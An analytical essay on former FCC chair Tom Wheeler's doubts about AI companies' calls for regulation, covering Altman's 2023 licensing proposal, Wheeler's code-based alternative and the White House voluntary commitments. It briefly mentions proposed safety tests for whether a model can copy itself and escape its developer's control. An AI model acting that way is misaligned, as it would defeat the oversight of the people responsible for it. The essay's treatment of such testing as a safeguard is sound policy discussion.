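# Tom Wheeler's skepticism of AI companies' calls to be regulated

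## Who Tom Wheeler is and why he distrusts rules written by industry

Tom Wheeler is an American businessman, author and former regulator. From November 2013 to January 2017 he chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that oversees broadcasting, telephone, cable and satellite services. He is now a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. McCarthy reported in *Ex-US media regulator Tom Wheeler* (2026) that Wheeler, at 80, still writes "prodigiously" on technology regulation. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems, and leading AI companies made a set of safety promises to the White House. Wheeler agreed that AI needed rules, but he doubted that rules shaped by the companies would protect the public.

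### From lobbyist to regulator

Wheeler spent much of his career representing industry. He joined the cable television trade association in 1976 and became its president in 1979. From 1992 to 2004 he ran the CTIA, the wireless carriers' trade association. The Los Angeles Times (2017) described him as the two industries' top lobbyist in Washington in the 1980s and 1990s. Both industries later put him in their halls of fame. According to Brookings' profile *Tom Wheeler*, President Obama joked that this made him "the Bo Jackson of telecom", after the athlete who played both professional baseball and football.

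In September 2003, as customers complained about cell phone service, the CTIA published a ten-point voluntary code. Carriers' promises included a 14-day trial for new customers, coverage maps and clearer disclosure of rates. CBS News' *Wireless Carriers Adopt Guidelines* reported Wheeler's claim that the code showed the industry could police itself and government didn't need to intervene. He dismissed heavy regulation as "old monopolistic think". Janee Briesemeister of Consumers Union, a consumer group, answered that the carriers were offering "vague promises that can't be enforced". Senator Charles Schumer granted only that the code might make "a good public-relations gambit", according to Gregson's *With much fanfare, CTIA unveils consumer code amid criticism* (2003). Twenty years later, Wheeler made the same argument about AI that Briesemeister had made about the carriers.

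He dealt with the same association as a regulator in 2013. FCC staff had spent eight months negotiating with the CTIA over customers' right to unlock their phones for use on another carrier's network once their contracts ended. The two sides agreed on everything except whether carriers had to tell customers when a phone became eligible. Ten days after taking office, Wheeler wrote to the CTIA's president that without such notice the program would be "a hollow shell". In the letter, which the FCC (2013) published, he also threatened regulation, writing that it was time "for the industry to act voluntarily or for the FCC to regulate". The largest carriers gave in within a month, as the White House's *Answering the Call on Cell Phone Unlocking* (2013) records. Consumer Reports (2013) welcomed the deal but called it "only a microscopic step", since customers still had to struggle with unlocking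 codes and incompatible networks.

So Wheeler was open to voluntary codes when he arrived at the FCC. He welcomed the unlocking deal as an example of his "see-saw rule", quoted in eWeek's *CTIA, Five Largest Carriers Agree to Let Consumers Unlock Devices*: the more an industry meaningfully regulates itself, the less government has to do. In a speech that December, he encouraged companies to write more such codes and said the FCC would monitor them, according to Telecompetitor's *Wheeler Vows to Promote Competition, Open Internet, Cellphone Unlocking*. The important difference from 2003 was that an agency was now ready to impose a rule if the carriers refused.

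Wheeler's FCC adopted net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from discriminating among websites, along with rules on privacy and cybersecurity. Many people had expected a former lobbyist to go easy on his old clients. The comedian John Oliver, who had compared Wheeler's appointment to hiring a dingo as a babysitter, later conceded that he was a "good dingo". Columbia Journalism Review's *Tom Wheeler* (2021) recounts this history and how the FCC undid his main achievements under the next chairman. The Hill's *FCC chairman tilts the seesaw toward regulation* criticized Wheeler for talking of competition while moving toward more rules. In August 2020 he and two colleagues, Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman, proposed a new Digital Platform Agency to oversee technology companies.

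Wheeler says his time at the FCC taught him how to interpret what executives ask for. In *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, an interview with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), he recalled chief executives telling him that tight rules stifled innovation and investment. Three times he tried looser rules, which specified the effect he wanted and left the method to the company. The executives then complained of "regulatory uncertainty". He concluded that they wanted no regulation at all. This is one man's recollection, without names or dates, and a company can honestly dislike both kinds of rule. But few commentators on AI policy have, like Wheeler, used a voluntary code to keep regulators away and later been a regulator facing companies that wanted the same.

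### Self-regulation and regulatory capture

An industry can end up in charge of its own rules in two ways. Under self-regulation, companies write and enforce their own rules, as the carriers did in 2003. Under regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

A captured agency can be worse for a would-be competitor than no agency, because its rules have the force of law. A standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares from 1938. It let the 16 existing airlines keep their routes, and over the next four decades it turned down nearly a hundred petitions for new service. *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975) cited considerable evidence that the board had shielded the established carriers from new rivals and let them charge as much as 50 to 100 percent more than they could have without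 it. Congress voted in 1978 to dismantle the system.

### The argument from the platform era

Wheeler made his general case in his 2023 book *Techlash: Who Makes the Rules in the Digital Gilded Age?* Mark Twain gave the name "Gilded Age" to the period that began in the 1870s, when industrial barons set the terms of the new economy until government stepped in.

In an earlier Brookings paper, *Who makes the rules in the new Gilded Age?*, Wheeler wrote that a new technology opens niches that have no rules because the niches did not exist before. Whoever opens a niche decides how business works there. At the launch of his book, transcribed in Brookings' *Techlash* (2023), Wheeler called this early rule-making good, because innovators are the ones who see where things are going. The problem comes later, when their rules conflict with other people's rights and government has still not acted.

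Rules written by industry favor the companies that write them. Wheeler calls this "entirely natural" in his June 2023 Brookings essay, *The three challenges of AI regulation*, and his argument doesn't depend on bad faith. A company that makes its money from advertising will probably allow itself to collect a lot of personal data if it can set its own limit.

Wheeler writes that for about twenty years the online platforms asked government to leave them alone, and for the most part it did. The companies took people's private information, often without permission, and turned it into a corporate asset that they used to hold on to their markets. Social media companies chose what to show people by how well it held their attention, whether or not it was true, and misinformation spread. In *Big Tech won. Now what?* (Brookings, 2023), he described how concentrated the markets were, with Google handling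 92 percent of search queries, Apple making 55 percent of US smartphone sales, and Amazon holding 39 percent of US online retail.

Wheeler extended this argument to AI. Large models need data and computing power, and the platform companies had already amassed both. He thought it "not an accident" that the firms leading in AI were the ones that had profited from hoarding their users' information. He argued that the country would repeat its mistake if it gave these companies the same freedom again. A Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Techlash* (2023) found him persuasive that technology executives cannot regulate themselves, though "somewhat unspecific" about what to do instead.

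### The exchange with Eric Schmidt

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had just defended the opposite view. On NBC in May 2023, he said he feared "premature regulation", which he said governments always write "in a restrictive way" (Fortune, 2023). He preferred an agreement among the key players not to race to the bottom. He said nobody in government could get AI oversight right, and that he would rather "have the current companies define reasonable boundaries".

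Wheeler replied in his June essay that this was the platforms' old "leave us alone" position, and that its results were plain to see. He argued that companies that made their own rules for AI would become "pseudo-governments", and he expected the pursuit of profit to override any guardrails they set. The point about profit is his better one against Schmidt, because an agreement among rivals lasts only until one of them sees more profit in breaking it, and somebody has to be able to punish the one that does.

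Schmidt was right that government lacked expertise, and Wheeler partly agrees. He writes that AI can outstrip the government's existing knowledge and authority. When Rozenshtein asked him how an agency could compete with Silicon Valley salaries, Wheeler offered little beyond special efforts on pay and the point that a government program had sequenced the human genome. Schmidt also didn't want companies left wholly to themselves. By November 2023 he was restating his support for global oversight through bodies modeled on the UN's climate panel and the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to MeriTalk.

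According to a note under the Brookings essay, Google, Microsoft and Meta are "general, unrestricted donors" to the institution, and the findings are the author's alone. The October 2023 essay also lists Amazon as a donor. Wheeler attacks these companies by name, so any influence from the donations would presumably have softened his criticism of them, which makes the disclosure a poor reason to discount it.

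### Did self-regulation fail, or did Congress?

The familiar harms Wheeler lists happened while the platforms wrote their own rules and Congress wrote almost none, so it is hard to tell from that record whether self-regulation or Congress's inaction was to blame.

The senators who joined Wheeler at his book launch mostly blamed Congress. Peter Welch of Vermont pointed to Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online services from liability for most of what their users post, and said Congress had given the industry "carte blanche". The moderator, Cecilia Kang of *The New York Times*, said she had seen more than a dozen data privacy bills introduced and "nothing happen". Wheeler doesn't dispute any of this, and wrote in his June essay that innovators made the rules "in large part because the American government has failed to do so".

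There is evidence that self-regulation can work better when the government might step in. In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021) studied how earlier industries handled similar problems, including movies, video games, broadcast advertising and airline reservation systems. They favor combining self-regulation with credible threats of government regulation, though they call their sample small and exploratory. Wheeler's phone-unlocking deal fits that pattern, since the carriers had talked for eight months and then agreed within weeks of his ultimatum.

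The platforms' record therefore shows only what to expect from voluntary rules when companies have no reason to fear binding ones, a narrower claim than Wheeler sometimes makes. That is still enough to answer Schmidt, who wanted the companies to set rules first so that government would hold off on regulating.

The comparison with AI is looser. In 2023 the most talked-about AI company was OpenAI, which had never run a search engine or a social network, and Wheeler describes how its ChatGPT sent Google "reeling". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company with the most user data wins. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI partly supports the comparison, since the newcomer needed an established company's money. By February 2026 Wheeler was writing more cautiously of "many of the same companies", and of the three AI products he discussed by name, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude,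 only Google's Gemini came from one of the old platforms.

The harms of AI also differ from those of social media. Wheeler told Frazier and colleagues that he sorts AI problems into three groups: acts that are already illegal, such as fraud; problems the country has swept "under the rug for the last 25 years", such as lost privacy; and "unknown unknowns". Experience with social media is a good guide to the second group. It is much less useful for the third, though it does show that waiting for the harm to become obvious is a bad plan.

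Altman's request was also different from the platforms'. They had mostly asked government to stay away, while he asked for an agency with the power to stop his own company. The failure of self-regulation is not an argument against such an agency, so Wheeler needed the other half of his case to object to Altman. That half is the danger that established companies will use a government regulator for their own benefit.

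### The lesson of the 1996 Telecommunications Act

Wheeler returned to that danger in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*, published in February 2026, thirty years after President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act. In 1996 digital technology was erasing the lines between telephone, cable and broadcasting. Congress left open which technology would win and told the FCC to find the chokepoints where established companies could block new ones, above all the "last mile", the physical connection into a customer's home. The FCC carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions to do so.

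Wheeler concludes from this that technological transitions produce bottlenecks, which become "the birthplace of durable private power". He sees possible bottlenecks at every layer of the AI business, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. He expects the contest to move to applications because cheaper and open models are reducing the profits from the models themselves. He would require the companies that control these layers to give others access on fair terms before turning to matters such as safety audits, reasoning that nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test.

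Wheeler's own account of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 is not very encouraging about using laws against bottlenecks. The act was aimed at them, but he writes that "scale won" in the years that followed. Broadcasting grew more concentrated, a few national companies absorbed the local cable operators, and much of the old AT&T, which an antitrust suit had broken up, came back together. Wheeler also writes that the act did not address the emerging internet, which is only partly right, since Section 230 was part of the same statute.

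Michael Nelson, who had worked on the act in the Clinton White House, drew a harsher lesson from it at the launch of *Techlash*. He said the administration had drafted a slim bill in 1994, but after two years in Congress it was a "monster" because every part of the telecom industry had inserted language to hold back the others. He put the chance of getting a comprehensive digital agency at one in a thousand, citing capture, lobbying for private advantage and campaign money, and asked how its supporters would get past the people who liked things as they were. The senators talked about campaign finance, and Wheeler made a joke from *Casablanca* about gambling on the premises.

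## Sam Altman's call for a licensing agency in May 2023

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman called for a licensing agency in testimony before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for challenging the AI industry's claims, also testified. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records a friendly session. Senator Richard Durbin called it "historic" that large companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them".

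### What Altman and Microsoft proposed

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman first proposed a federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the license of a company that broke the rules. He also proposed safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as one that checks whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control, and he wanted independent experts to audit the results. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

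Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should set the threshold for requiring a license. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing that went into a model, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or behavior or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for much more powerful systems than those of 2023.

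Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of creating an agency. Altman said the pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google" and on the few other leaders, and that he didn't want burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. Marcus then raised regulatory capture, warning that the government might look busy while "we just keep out the little players". The senators had heard the main objection to licensing and Altman's answer to it before Wheeler wrote about either.

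The industry was divided. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted existing ones to enforce rules on particular high-risk uses of AI, though she accepted that some tools might need a license. Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was softer than his answer to Kennedy. It suggested "licensing or registration", and registration can mean only telling the government what a company is doing.

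Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a similar proposal on May 25, when the company published *Governing AI* (2023). "We would benefit from a new agency," he said in a Washington speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023). Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that Microsoft thought existing law could handle most uses of AI. The company made an exception for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build their products. It wanted licenses for the most powerful of these and for the data centers that train and run them. Since Microsoft rents out data centers, a startup without its own might have had to buy computing from Microsoft or another licensed rival.

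### The moat argument

Wheeler replied in his June 2023 Brookings essay and again in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea". He agreed that AI needed safety standards and a dedicated agency to enforce them, but he rejected licensing as the main tool. He wrote that getting a federal license can be like building a moat around a castle and pulling up the drawbridge.

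A license adds cost and delay for anyone who wants to challenge the established companies. Suppose that getting and keeping a license costs $20 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers, whatever the size of the company. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on the license, while a startup with $40 million would spend half. Suppose also that the agency takes six months to decide and that the startup spends $5 million a month on staff and computing. The startup would spend another $30 million before it could sell its new model, while the large company kept selling its old ones. Because the gap in license spending comes from a fixed cost, a fee that rose with revenue would shrink it, and an exemption for small companies would remove it.

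The license also changes where companies compete. A challenger with a better or cheaper product has to persuade an agency before it can sell to customers. That favors established companies, which can use their political influence with the agency.

Wheeler says he saw this happen at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcast licenses were originally supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. He writes that these expectations eroded "at the behest of the industry", until the licenses mainly protected the businesses that held them.

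The airwaves are an imperfect comparison, though, because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so a broadcast license has to shut others out. An AI agency could license every company that passed its tests, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. Even that kind of licensing can discourage newcomers. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, cites a median cost of $985 million to bring a new medicine to market, though that figure includes research and so overstates the cost of approval alone. The paper also cites a finding that new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established manufacturers.

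In 2024 Wheeler added an objection about open models, which anyone can download and modify for free. Licensing the largest models would do nothing about harm from the smaller ones. He compared the unlicensed use of open models to pirate radio. One station the FCC shut down during his time there consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

That is a good reason not to rely on licensing alone, but it weakens the moat argument. Wheeler himself quotes the complaint in a leaked Google email that "We have no moat", because open models had made experimenting so cheap. If a rival can compete with a small unlicensed model, the license is not much of a barrier. Raising the threshold for a license burdens fewer small companies but leaves more models unsupervised, so Wheeler's two complaints can't both apply fully to the same threshold.

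### The warning about Europe

Eight days after the hearing (Wheeler counts nine), Altman criticized the European Union's draft AI Act. He said OpenAI would try to comply, but if it couldn't, "we will cease operating". Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called this blackmail. Wheeler used the episode to show how quickly the general agreement on regulation broke down over specific rules.

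Wheeler left out Altman's retraction of his threat to leave Europe. By that Friday, Altman had written that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. Wheeler's essay mentions a European Parliament vote of June 14, almost three weeks later, so he had time to include the retraction.

Altman's stated reason was that "there are technical limits to what's possible", quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns*. The Decoder's *AI overregulation OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees EU exit an option* (2023) treated his point as obvious, since a company that can't obey a law can't operate under it. Someone who wants regulation can also think a particular bill is bad.

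Besides complaining in public, OpenAI lobbied to weaken the act while calling for stronger guardrails, Perrigo reported for TIME in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). Perrigo obtained the documents from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They concerned changes that would have reduced the burden on OpenAI.

Altman asked Washington to license future systems, while the European draft could have regulated tools OpenAI already had. A company can sincerely support the first and oppose the second, but it is also hard to think of two positions that would have burdened OpenAI less at the time.

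### The reversal in 2025

On May 8, 2025, Altman and Smith testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI, as he said Europe had. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered. Smith agreed and warned against "pre-approval requirements", including any that states might impose. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) described the session as a notable shift for leaders such as Altman, who had embraced regulation two years earlier.

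Cruz had worded his question to get that answer, and nobody asked Altman about a license only for the most dangerous systems. Altman also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good". But in 2023 he had called for licensing, which is a form of prior approval, and had wanted models to pass specific tests before release. Now he said the country didn't need the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set AI standards, though it "can be helpful". He was happy for the industry to develop the standards and for a government body to adopt them afterward.

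If OpenAI had wanted licensing in order to keep rivals out, it would have had little reason to change its mind by 2025. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by then, and the company could presumably have afforded a license more easily than in 2023. A more plausible self-interested motive is that OpenAI welcomed rules while they were distant and popular, and resisted them once they might interfere with its business. However, that explanation would fit almost anything the company did.

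The politics had changed as well. In 2023 Lindsey Graham, a Republican, asked Altman whether his tools should be licensed and praised him for agreeing. By 2025 President Trump had reversed much of the Biden administration's AI policy, and even Schatz, a Democrat, said he knew of nobody on his side of the committee who wanted European-style preapproval. Altman told each committee roughly what its leaders wanted to hear. Altman himself said he had become more afraid of regulation going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works".

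Altman's motive remains uncertain, but his reversal supports Wheeler's broader distrust, because it shows that Congress can't count on an executive who asks for regulation to still support it once there is a bill.

### The case for licensing dangerous systems

Some harms can't be undone. If a model helped someone create a new pathogen, a fine would come too late, and nobody can recall a model that thieves have copied. Graham compared AI to nuclear plants, which companies can't build without permission.

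Guha and colleagues summarize a similar proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom were OpenAI researchers. A developer would need a license to widely release a model whose risk to public safety passed a high threshold of severity. The group thought a license to develop such models might also be necessary, since someone could steal a model before its release or a company could use it without releasing it. To get a development license, a developer might have to protect the model against theft and assess the risks before training began.

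Wheeler answers this only briefly. He writes that the government can require "red teams", which probe a system for dangers, without a license, as President Biden's executive order on AI showed. He also thinks that AI will have transformed society "long before the hypothetical apocalypse". Compulsory testing would provide much of the benefit of a license, but by itself it doesn't let anyone stop a release when the results are bad, which is the main reason to have a license.

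A high threshold would also address part of Wheeler's complaint about competition. The startup in the invented example would pay nothing if its models fell below the threshold. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that only a relatively small number of companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and he saw some benefit in having fewer companies to watch. But a startup would lose the exemption once it became a serious rival to OpenAI, and it would then face a cost that the leading companies had already absorbed.

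A licensing threshold is also hard to keep in the right place. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, was trained on 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days. That is about 553,000 chip-hours, or roughly $800,000 at the lowest hourly price they cite. As costs fall, a limit based on computing misses models as capable as those it used to cover, and a limit based on capability covers more developers than an agency can police. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most.

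A few years could be valuable if governments used them to prepare defenses, and Altman said that a computing threshold would have to change over time. But Narayanan and Kapoor also see a safety risk in having fewer developers. When thousands of applications run on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them.

Guha and colleagues are doubtful about licensing for more practical reasons. Regulators would have to set standards for general-purpose models before anyone knew all the models' uses, and decide which updates required a new license. They also consider licensing "particularly susceptible to capture", citing research that links lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance of a state licensing health care occupations. They acknowledge that licensing improved the quality of care in some previously unregulated occupations.

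Their advice also conflicts with Wheeler's position, because they recommend against a new super-agency for AI. Existing agencies have expertise that a single licensing body might duplicate or fail to use. The FDA, for instance, had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022.

### Wheeler's enforceable codes

Wheeler wanted the new agency to oversee behavioral standards, his term for rules about how companies treat people and competitors. Technology companies already cooperate on technical standards, such as those for mobile phones, and revise them as the technology changes. He would use a similar process for conduct and give the results the force of law. His June 2023 Brookings essay sets out six steps:

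1. The agency chooses a problem and sets a timetable.
2. It presents its own analysis of the harmful behavior and possible remedies, which Wheeler calls the "prosecutor's brief".
3. A group of experts from industry, civil society and government drafts a code in response.
4. The group submits the code by the deadline, and the agency approves or edits it line by line.
5. The agency enforces the approved code.
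6. An advisory group from industry, universities and civil society follows the results and identifies new problems, and the process begins again.

The codes would address a product's effects and leave its design to the company. Wheeler's favorite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a giggling toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC made sure the signal didn't interfere with other devices but had no say in how the toy otherwise worked.

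Wheeler offers two supervised self-regulatory organizations as precedents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates parts of the financial markets through a code the industry developed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), also led by its industry, develops policies to prevent blackouts under the oversight of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. These examples show that an agency can let others draft binding rules. Wheeler gives no evidence of how well either body has resisted its industry's influence, and both are more industry-led than the process he proposes.

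AI companies could try to capture that process too. They know more about their systems than anyone else, and they can afford to send people to every meeting. Senator Richard Blumenthal warned at the 2023 hearing that companies would "run circles" around any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Altman himself recommended "multi-stakeholder processes" for writing and updating safety standards, so he evidently didn't see them as a threat to OpenAI.

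The codes could also make it harder for new companies to compete with established ones. Wheeler wants public interest responsibilities for "all providers of AI", including startups that Altman's threshold would exempt. He would adjust the rules to the risk, but a small company in a high-risk field could still face a large fixed cost.

The agency's main protection is that it describes the problem before the companies start drafting and has the final say on the code. If it published its initial analysis, outsiders could see which remedies the code left out. This works only if the agency is independent, and an independent agency could probably run a fair licensing system as well. Wheeler also doesn't explain what happens if the group misses its deadline or can't agree. In 2013 the wireless carriers gave in on phone unlocking after he threatened to regulate them, and an AI agency would need the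 power to make the same threat.

Still, capture would do less damage to competition under Wheeler's plan. A captured licensing agency can keep a rival out of the market, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with new airlines. An agency that only approved codes could adopt weak rules or needlessly expensive ones, but a new company wouldn't need its permission to start. That freedom is a serious weakness if a system is capable of catastrophic harm, because the company could release it first and answer to the agency later.

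## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

Congress did not create the licensing agency that Altman had asked for. On July 21, 2023, about nine weeks after his testimony, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce a set of voluntary commitments, public promises that no law required them to make. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

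### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments in three groups:

- Safety: test new models for dangers before release, with help from outside experts, and share information about risks with other companies and governments. The tests were to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, bias and a model's ability to copy itself.
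- Security: protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned and that would let a thief run a copy, and reward outsiders who report flaws.
- Trust: mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what major new models can and can't do, study risks to society such as bias and lost privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

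The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2.

The commitments set no deadlines or penalties and assign nobody to check compliance. Some called for outside oversight, but the Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" and said new laws and enforcement would have to follow.

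### What Wheeler said, and when

Wheeler had written about voluntary AI standards shortly before the announcement. On May 23, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced an agreement with the European Union to develop an "AI Pact", a set of voluntary standards to apply until the EU's AI Act took effect. In his June essay for Brookings, Wheeler listed the pact among the industry's calls for regulation. He added that Google was not offering its chatbot, Bard, in the EU, reportedly because of European privacy rules.

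Wheeler's clearest statement on such promises is in the same essay. He wrote that companies already have a common-law duty of care to identify and reduce the harm their products might do, and he considered that duty enforceable. But he wrote that transparency, safety and responsibility were "only ideals until they are established as expectations through regulation".

Wheeler seems to have published nothing about the White House commitments in July or August. Others criticized them at once. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said in a statement that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" (EPIC 2023). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a research organization, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS 2023).

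Wheeler's first known comment on the commitments was friendlier. In Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), published on September 6, he and another former FCC official counted the commitments among the reasons for optimism about federal AI policy. They also wrote that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, was "charged with enforcing" them. That overstates the FTC's role. Neither the commitments nor the fact sheet released with them, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), mentions the FTC, which could act only under powers it already had.

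On October 30, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Fortune (2023) reported that the companies had promised in July to share such information and that the order made it a legal duty. At his book launch the next day, transcribed by Brookings, Wheeler said this requirement had "enforceable teeth" and called the rest of the order "aspirational". Senator Michael Bennet, a fellow panelist, wanted legislation because he didn't think the country could regulate "one administration at a time".

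Bennet's warning proved right. President Trump rescinded the binding order in 2025, but nobody undid the companies' voluntary promises, as Wang and colleagues point out. Wheeler is right to distinguish promises from enforceable rules, but a rule that the next president can cancel is not much more durable than a promise.

In *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings, July 2024), Wheeler and Blair Levin, also formerly of the FCC, called for regulation to close the gaps in voluntary commitments. Their example was the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 declaration whose signatories include Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican, but their objections apply equally to the White House commitments.

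### How the FTC could enforce a promise

The FTC's deception authority is its power to act against companies that mislead consumers, including by breaking public promises. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, an article from a law firm, explained soon after the announcement how the agency could use it:

1. A company makes a public promise. Executives from all seven companies affirmed the commitments at the White House, and several companies repeated them on their own websites.
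2. The company fails to do what it promised.
3. The FTC brings a deception case. It considers what a reasonable consumer would have understood from the company's statements as a whole, so careful wording doesn't always protect the company.

The FTC has previously brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programs for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. State governments have almost identical powers.

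The AI commitments would be harder to enforce. If a company released a new model without testing by outside experts, the FTC would first have to show that the promise covered that model. The company could argue that its model was not "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The agency would then have to prove that no adequate outside testing took place, though the commitments set no standard for how much testing is enough. It would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. A promise to "prioritize" research would be even harder to enforce.

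The FTC can demand documents that outsiders don't see. In July 2023 it was already investigating OpenAI, according to a press leak that Kelley Drye cited. The FTC can open such an inquiry under its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, without a breach of the 2023 commitments.

Deception law also does not apply to a company that makes no promises. The companies agreed only to what they were willing to accept, and Kelley Drye noted that the commitments seemed to contain nothing about the data used to train models. If the FTC did punish broken promises, careful lawyers would advise their clients to make fewer.

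Wheeler and his co-author also worried that a judge could see FTC enforcement of the AI commitments as a major question. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide such questions, which are matters of vast "economic and political significance". The danger seems greater for new rules on AI than for a deception case, in which the FTC would be holding a company to its own words. Still, most of the agency's privacy cases have ended in settlements, without a judge ruling on this approach.

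### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that the 16 signatories had done what they promised. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting threats from its own staff. They searched the companies' own publications up to December 31, 2024, and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

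The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent, IBM 53, and Nvidia and Salesforce 50. The others scored below 50 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
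| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing for dangers | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Palantir scores zero in one place in the paper and full marks in another. The top score overstates performance because companies that made no audio or image models got full credit for marking their output. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent.

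A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not necessarily mean the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company might protect its model weights well and have good reason not to disclose how. Some signatories developed few models of their own, so the promise to protect weights made little sense for them.

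Companies scored low on rewards for reporting flaws, and half of them scored zero. Secrecy is a poor excuse, because a company that wants outsiders to report problems has to tell them about the reward. Salesforce said its existing reward program met this commitment, but it didn't specify that the program covered its AI systems.

The researchers were generous on other points, giving Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They found the promise to "protect children" so vague that they questioned whether commitments of this kind meant much.

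The scores also can't show whether the promises changed the companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. Kelley Drye had noted in 2023 that some of the promises described things the companies commonly did.

The study supports Wheeler's complaint about oversight more than any claim that the companies cheated. Researchers who reviewed hundreds of documents still couldn't tell whether many of the promises had been kept. The study doesn't show that binding rules would have worked better, because it didn't compare these companies with others under a legal duty. Wang and colleagues say there is still little evidence on that question.

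### The case for voluntary commitments

The main argument for the commitments was speed. Castro and Omaar (2023), of the research group Center for Data Innovation, wrote in *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance on Managing AI Risks* that such promises "can be created and refined much faster" than laws. The White House got its commitments in about two months, while Wheeler's preferred agency needed an act of Congress.

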